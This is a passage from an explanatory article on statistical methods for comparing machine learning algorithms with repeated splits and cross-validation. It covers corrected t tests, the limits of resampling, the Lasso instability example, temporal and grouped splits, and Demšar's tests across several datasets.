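Large differences remain significant after a correction. The corrected standard error for 25 results with 20% test folds is about 2.7 times the ordinary one. This would widen ChemProp's interval from 15–19 points to about 12–22 points, still far from zero. Smaller differences may not remain significant.

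Ash and colleagues also advise against repeated random splits because the results depend too strongly on each other. A reader commenting on the preprint, *Practically significant method comparison protocols for machine learning* (2024), asked where the cited paper supported this claim. The reader also noted that random splits seem very similar to repeated cross-validation and are easier to combine with special ways of grouping molecules.

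Test sets also overlap in repeated cross-validation. Two folds from the same round share no test cases, but two folds from different rounds share a fifth of their test cases on average, as two random 80:20 splits do. In a 5×5 design, for any one result, 20 of the other 24 come from different rounds. Repeated cross-validation has the advantage of testing every case equally often, but a valid statistical test has to allow for the overlap in both designs.

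### A procedure for five to ten splits

The steps below suit a comparison of two algorithms on one dataset with 80:20 splits.

1. **Choose the question and the margin.** Before training anything, write down whether the aim is to show that A is better, that A is no worse, or that the two are equivalent. Write down the margin in points and the reason for it, and add one smaller and one larger margin as a check.
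2. **Fix the number of splits.** Ten is a good default. If only five training runs per algorithm are feasible, use 5-fold cross-validation. Give both algorithms the same splits, keep the class proportions equal, and do all tuning inside the training part.
3. **Average any internal repeats** within each split, then calculate the paired differences, their mean and their standard deviation s. Look at the individual differences for failed runs.
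4. **Calculate the intervals.** Multiply s by the number in the table, then add the result to the mean and subtract it from the mean. The numbers include the correction for overlapping 80:20 splits, and the row for five also works for one run of 5-fold cross-validation.

| Splits | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.43 × s | 1.86 × s |
| 6 | 1.30 × s | 1.66 × s |
| 8 | 1.16 × s | 1.45 × s |
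| 10 | 1.08 × s | 1.34 × s |

5. **Compare the intervals with zero and the margin.** Use the 95% interval to claim that one algorithm is better, better by more than the margin, or no worse. Use the 90% interval to claim equivalence. If none of these claims holds, the result is undecided.
6. **Check the assumptions.** Repeat step 5 with the other two margins. Then recalculate the standard error with a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.2, by replacing the 0.25 in the corrected formula with 0.43. If the conclusion changes, say so.
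7. **Report the interval together with the margin**, and publish the paired differences so that readers can apply margins of their own.

Before the comparison, a researcher can also use the multipliers to work out the narrowest margin that could show equivalence, taking s from an earlier study or a few trial splits. With ten splits and an s of 2.3 points, that margin is about 2.5 points. A researcher who needs a 1-point margin would then know that this experiment can't show equivalence, and that a few more splits won't change that.

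In the running example, the procedure gives equivalence with a margin of 5 points, but only narrowly. With a correlation of 0.3, the p-value rises to 0.06 and the result no longer holds. With a margin of 1 or 2 points, the comparison is undecided. If the choice can't wait for more data, the researcher can pick A for its higher average, or B if it is cheaper and a possible loss of up to about 5 points is acceptable.

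## What can repeated splits of one dataset not show?

In the running example, the corrected 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to 5.3 points. Even if the correction for overlapping splits were exactly right, the interval would describe only how the two algorithms compare on average when trained on 800 cases from the population behind this dataset. It would not support the broader claims researchers often want to make, such as that the final model is 84% accurate or that A will also do better on next year's data.

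### The average score and the final model

Researchers often retrain the winning model on all the data and report the average score over the splits as the final model's accuracy. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that this average is a poor estimate of that particular model's accuracy. It is a better estimate of the average accuracy of the models the same algorithm would produce from other datasets of the same size, drawn from the same population.

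They prove this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. The fitted model's true error depends on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the model's predictions and the training outcomes. Once the inputs are fixed, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent. A good cross-validation score is therefore no sign that this particular fit is better than usual. A cross-validation result from a second dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would be just as informative about the fitted model's true error.

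The proof also covers the bootstrap and a single train-test split followed by retraining on all the data. The difference between the two targets hardly matters with few features and many cases, but it matters more when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. Bates and colleagues prove nothing about more complex algorithms, but earlier researchers had noticed that cross-validation tracks the error of the fitted model only weakly.

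The average over splits estimates the quantity that matters to anyone comparing algorithms, but it is hard to judge how far off the estimate might be. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. They computed 90% intervals from 10-fold cross-validation as if all the prediction errors were independent. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, estimates the variance from many subsamples of the data. It gave roughly correct coverage in many of their examples, but they did not try it for choosing between models.

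In the running example, an author can still write that A was 2.2 points more accurate than B on average when both trained on 800 cases. To report the final model's accuracy, they need a test set that they did not use to train or choose it.

### Why the algorithm is a harder target than the fitted models

The thirty models fitted for each algorithm in the running example are fairly easy to evaluate, but a claim about the algorithm also covers training sets that nobody has collected.

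Suppose that algorithm A fails badly whenever its training set contains a certain kind of corrupted record, and that one record in 1,000 is of this kind. About 37% of datasets with 1,000 records contain none. A researcher with one of those datasets will never see a failure, however many splits they run. Yet about 55% of new training sets of 800 records would contain at least one corrupted record and cause a failure.

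Luo and Barber prove that no clever test can get around this problem. They consider tests that treat the algorithm as a black box, which means that the analyst can run it as often as they like, even on simulated data, but learns about it only from the results. They also require the false positive rate to stay at or below α for every pair of algorithms and every population. If A's true lead is Δ, the power of any such test is at most about

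$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/n},$$

where N is the number of cases available, n is the size of the training set, and Δ_max is the largest lead that any prediction rule could have over any other in this population. The exact formula has a small extra term that shrinks as N grows.

The lead Δ can't exceed Δ_max, so the expression in brackets is at most 2. With 80:20 splits, N/n is 1.25, so at the 0.05 level the power is at most about 12%, even if A is always right and B is always wrong. If some rule could classify every case correctly, the limit for a true lead of 2.2 points is about 5.3%, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

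Under the same assumption, the table shows the least data that could allow 80% power.

| True lead | Data needed, as a multiple of the training size | Cases needed for training sets of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 276 | 221,000 |
| 2.2 points | 126 | 101,000 |
| 5 points | 56 | 45,000 |
| 10 points | 29 | 23,000 |

Resampling helps little in the worst case. For the related problem of judging a single algorithm, Luo and Barber show that a very simple test does nearly as well as any test can. It splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each batch and tests each model on one new example. If the loss has no upper bound, as with squared error, no test of this kind can do better than chance.

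The corrected resampled t test had about 30% power to detect a lead of 2.2 points with only 1,000 cases, which seems to exceed the limit on power. This is possible because the test isn't valid for every algorithm. An algorithm with a rare hidden failure would violate the test's assumptions, although most algorithms probably don't fail this way.

Luo and Barber find that assuming the algorithms are stable, meaning that removing one training case barely changes the loss, doesn't raise the limit unless the stability is extreme. With 800 training cases, the limit still applies if the researcher knows only that removing one case changes whether the model is right for at most 0.25% of new cases. If the algorithms were much more stable, every training set of that size would give a nearly equally good model, so comparing one fitted model from each algorithm would be enough.

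A significant result from repeated splits supports a claim about the algorithms only with an assumption about how they behave on unseen training sets. An author who doesn't want to make that assumption can limit the claim to the fitted models.

### When the two models are nearly the same

Limiting the claim to the fitted models doesn't remove every difficulty. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, study intervals for the average error of the models that cross-validation actually trained. Earlier theory guarantees that these intervals are accurate for large datasets, provided that the comparison is relatively stable. They define relative stability through the ratio

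$$r=\frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here n is the number of training cases. In a comparison, γ measures how much replacing one training case changes the difference between the two models' losses on a new case, excluding any change that is the same for all new cases. σ² measures how much this difference, averaged over training sets, varies from one new case to the next. The comparison is relatively stable if r goes to zero as the dataset grows.

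For a single model, σ² stays well above zero because some cases are always harder than others. But two similar algorithms often converge on the same predictions as the data grow, so the difference in their losses shrinks on every case and σ² goes to zero. The comparison is then relatively stable only if γ shrinks faster than σ².

#### The Lasso example

Bayle and colleagues prove that this can fail for the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They compare two versions with nearly equal penalties, for example √n and √n + 1.

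The reason is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a simplified version that moves every ordinary regression coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount (the penalty divided by n), stopping at zero. If a feature clearly matters, its coefficient is far from the cut-off, and the two versions always differ by 1/n. If a feature is irrelevant, its coefficient is close to the cut-off, and one swapped training case can push it across, so the difference between the two versions jumps between 0 and 1/n.

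A coefficient typically varies by about 1/√n between datasets, and swapping one case moves it by about 1/n, so the chance that the swap causes a crossing is roughly 1/√n. γ is therefore about 1/n² × 1/√n, while σ² is about 1/n². As a result, the ratio r grows like √n, so a dataset 100 times larger makes r about ten times larger. r goes to zero for either version alone.

In their simulations, four of ten features mattered, and the datasets had between 100 and 100,000 cases. At the largest size, the intervals for the error of a single Lasso had accurate coverage. The intervals for the difference in error between the two Lassos contained the true value far less often than they should have, even though the researchers computed them with the true σ². Choosing the penalty by cross-validation inside each training set, as most users would, led to the same problem.

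#### How far the problem extends

The comparison was relatively stable for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, and for soft-thresholding when all ten features mattered. Bayle and colleagues make no claim about other algorithms, and their theory covers K-fold cross-validation rather than independent random splits. Luo and Barber point out that, conversely, two unstable algorithms can give a stable comparison if their noise cancels, so whether each algorithm is stable doesn't determine whether the comparison is.

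A safe but less precise alternative is to compute a valid 97.5% interval for each model separately. The interval for the difference then runs from the first model's lower limit minus the second's upper limit to the first's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. For large samples, it contains the true difference at least 95% of the time. The method ignores that both models were tested on the same cases, and in the soft-thresholding simulation its interval was orders of magnitude wider than the usual one. In the running example, the method with the corrected standard errors gives −6.5 to 10.9 points, compared with −0.9 to 5.3 for the paired interval.

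Claiming that two settings of the same algorithm are equivalent within a practical margin is therefore much safer than claiming a tiny but significant difference between them. In the Lasso example, both the true difference and the error in the interval become very small as the data grow, so they would fit easily inside any practical margin.

### Data from another time or place

Random splits draw the training and test cases from the same pool, so the two sets tend to be similar. Repeating the split therefore can't show how well a model will perform under the changes Hand described, such as later customers or patients at another hospital.

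The benchmark *TabReD* (2024) includes an experiment on whether this affects comparisons. The researchers made three splits of tabular data in which the test cases came later than the training cases, and three random splits of the same sizes. They compared several kinds of model, including neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. They averaged the results over 15 random seeds and the three splits.

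The ranking of the models and the size of the gaps between them depended on the type of split. Boosted trees did relatively better on random splits, possibly because a random split puts cases from the same period in both the training and test sets, and boosted trees may be better at exploiting this. Someone who needs predictions about the future could therefore choose the wrong model based on random splits, and a corrected test would only make them more confident in that choice.

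#### Harder splits don't always change the winner

Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, compared two tree-based classifiers on network traffic, some of which came from computers under the control of attackers. They drew 25 training sets of 2,000 connections and test sets of 1,000 for each way of splitting. The median balanced accuracy was:

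- 0.91 with random splits;
- 0.85 when they used known groups in the data to keep related connections together;
- 0.82 when they grouped similar connections with a clustering algorithm;
- 0.75 when they filled the test set with the most unusual connections.

The two classifiers performed about equally well throughout, although random splits overestimated how well either would handle unfamiliar traffic.

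Deliberately hard splits can also give misleading results. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, trained four models to divide words into their meaningful parts in 19 languages. They first set aside new test samples, then split the remaining words either at random or so that the test words were as different as possible from the training words (adversarial splits). Random splits gave scores close to those on the new samples, while adversarial splits gave much lower scores. Model rankings from random splits also carried over to the new samples more consistently than rankings from adversarial splits.

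This is good evidence for random splits when the future data resemble the present data. It is weaker evidence for a real change of setting, because the new samples came from the same word lists. Liu and Dorr could not find data from separate domains for these languages.

#### Matching the split to the claim

The split should imitate the way people will use the model. A bank that predicts next year's defaults can test on the latest year, and a hospital can keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. A chemist who wants predictions for new kinds of molecule can keep molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, together.

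Such splits are harder to repeat. A dataset may contain only three usable test periods, and the cut-off for t is 4.3 with three paired differences, compared with 2.26 with ten. Drawing more random splits would give a narrower interval, but it would not show how the models compare on cases from other periods. An author who has only random splits can still claim that A did better on cases like those in the dataset, and should say when and where those cases come from.

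### What several datasets add

A researcher needs several datasets to claim that A is better on a type of problem rather than on one dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, explains that using several datasets also makes the statistics simpler. The sample consists of the datasets, and repeated splits only provide a reliable score for each one. The overlap between splits no longer distorts the test, because the test uses the variation between datasets. In the running example, all 60 training runs would contribute a single number, the mean difference of 2.2 points.

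Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two algorithms across datasets. The test requires independent results, so it is unsuitable for overlapping splits, but results from separate datasets can be independent. He prefers it to a t test because a 2-point gain may mean something different on an easy problem than on a hard one, and because one unusual dataset can dominate an average.

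His example compares C4.5, a decision-tree program, with and without tuning of the minimum number of cases in each leaf. Across 14 datasets, the tuned version had a higher AUC on ten, a lower one on two and the same on two. Ranking the differences by size and adding up the ranks in favor of each version gives 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the other. With 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level, so the tuned version's advantage is significant.

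#### How many datasets

A two-sided Wilcoxon test needs at least six datasets to reach p < 0.05. If the algorithms are equally good and there are no ties, the chance that the same one wins on all N datasets is 2/2^N, which is 0.0625 for five datasets and 0.031 for six. Demšar's table for the sign test, which only counts wins, lists five wins out of five as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact p-value is 0.0625.

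Six datasets are enough for a p-value below 0.05 only if A wins on all of them. If A loses on just the one with the smallest difference, the p-value is 0.0625. With eight datasets, A could lose on the one with the third-smallest difference and the p-value would still be 0.039.

#### Common mistakes with several datasets

Some researchers run a significance test on each dataset and count only the significant wins, which can miss a consistent lead. In Demšar's example, A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets but never significantly. The count of significant wins is zero, yet it is hard to believe that A was lucky every time. Such a lead could still be too small to matter.

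For more than two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which compares their average ranks across the datasets. In his example with four versions of C4.5, the test showed a significant difference among the four, but the follow-up test for all pairs showed no significant difference between any two at the 0.05 level. The largest gap in average rank was 1.18, and significance required 1.25. In follow-up tests on average ranks, the result for two algorithms can also depend on which others are in the comparison. A separate Wilcoxon test for each pair avoids this, but needs a correction for the number of pairs.

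Results on several datasets support claims only about similar problems. Researchers usually pick datasets because they are public and convenient, so the datasets are rarely a random sample of real problems. Two datasets from the same source may share its quirks and so provide less evidence than two independent ones. If A does better across 14 small medical datasets, an author can reasonably claim that it tends to do better on such datasets, but should still compare the models before choosing A for a new one.
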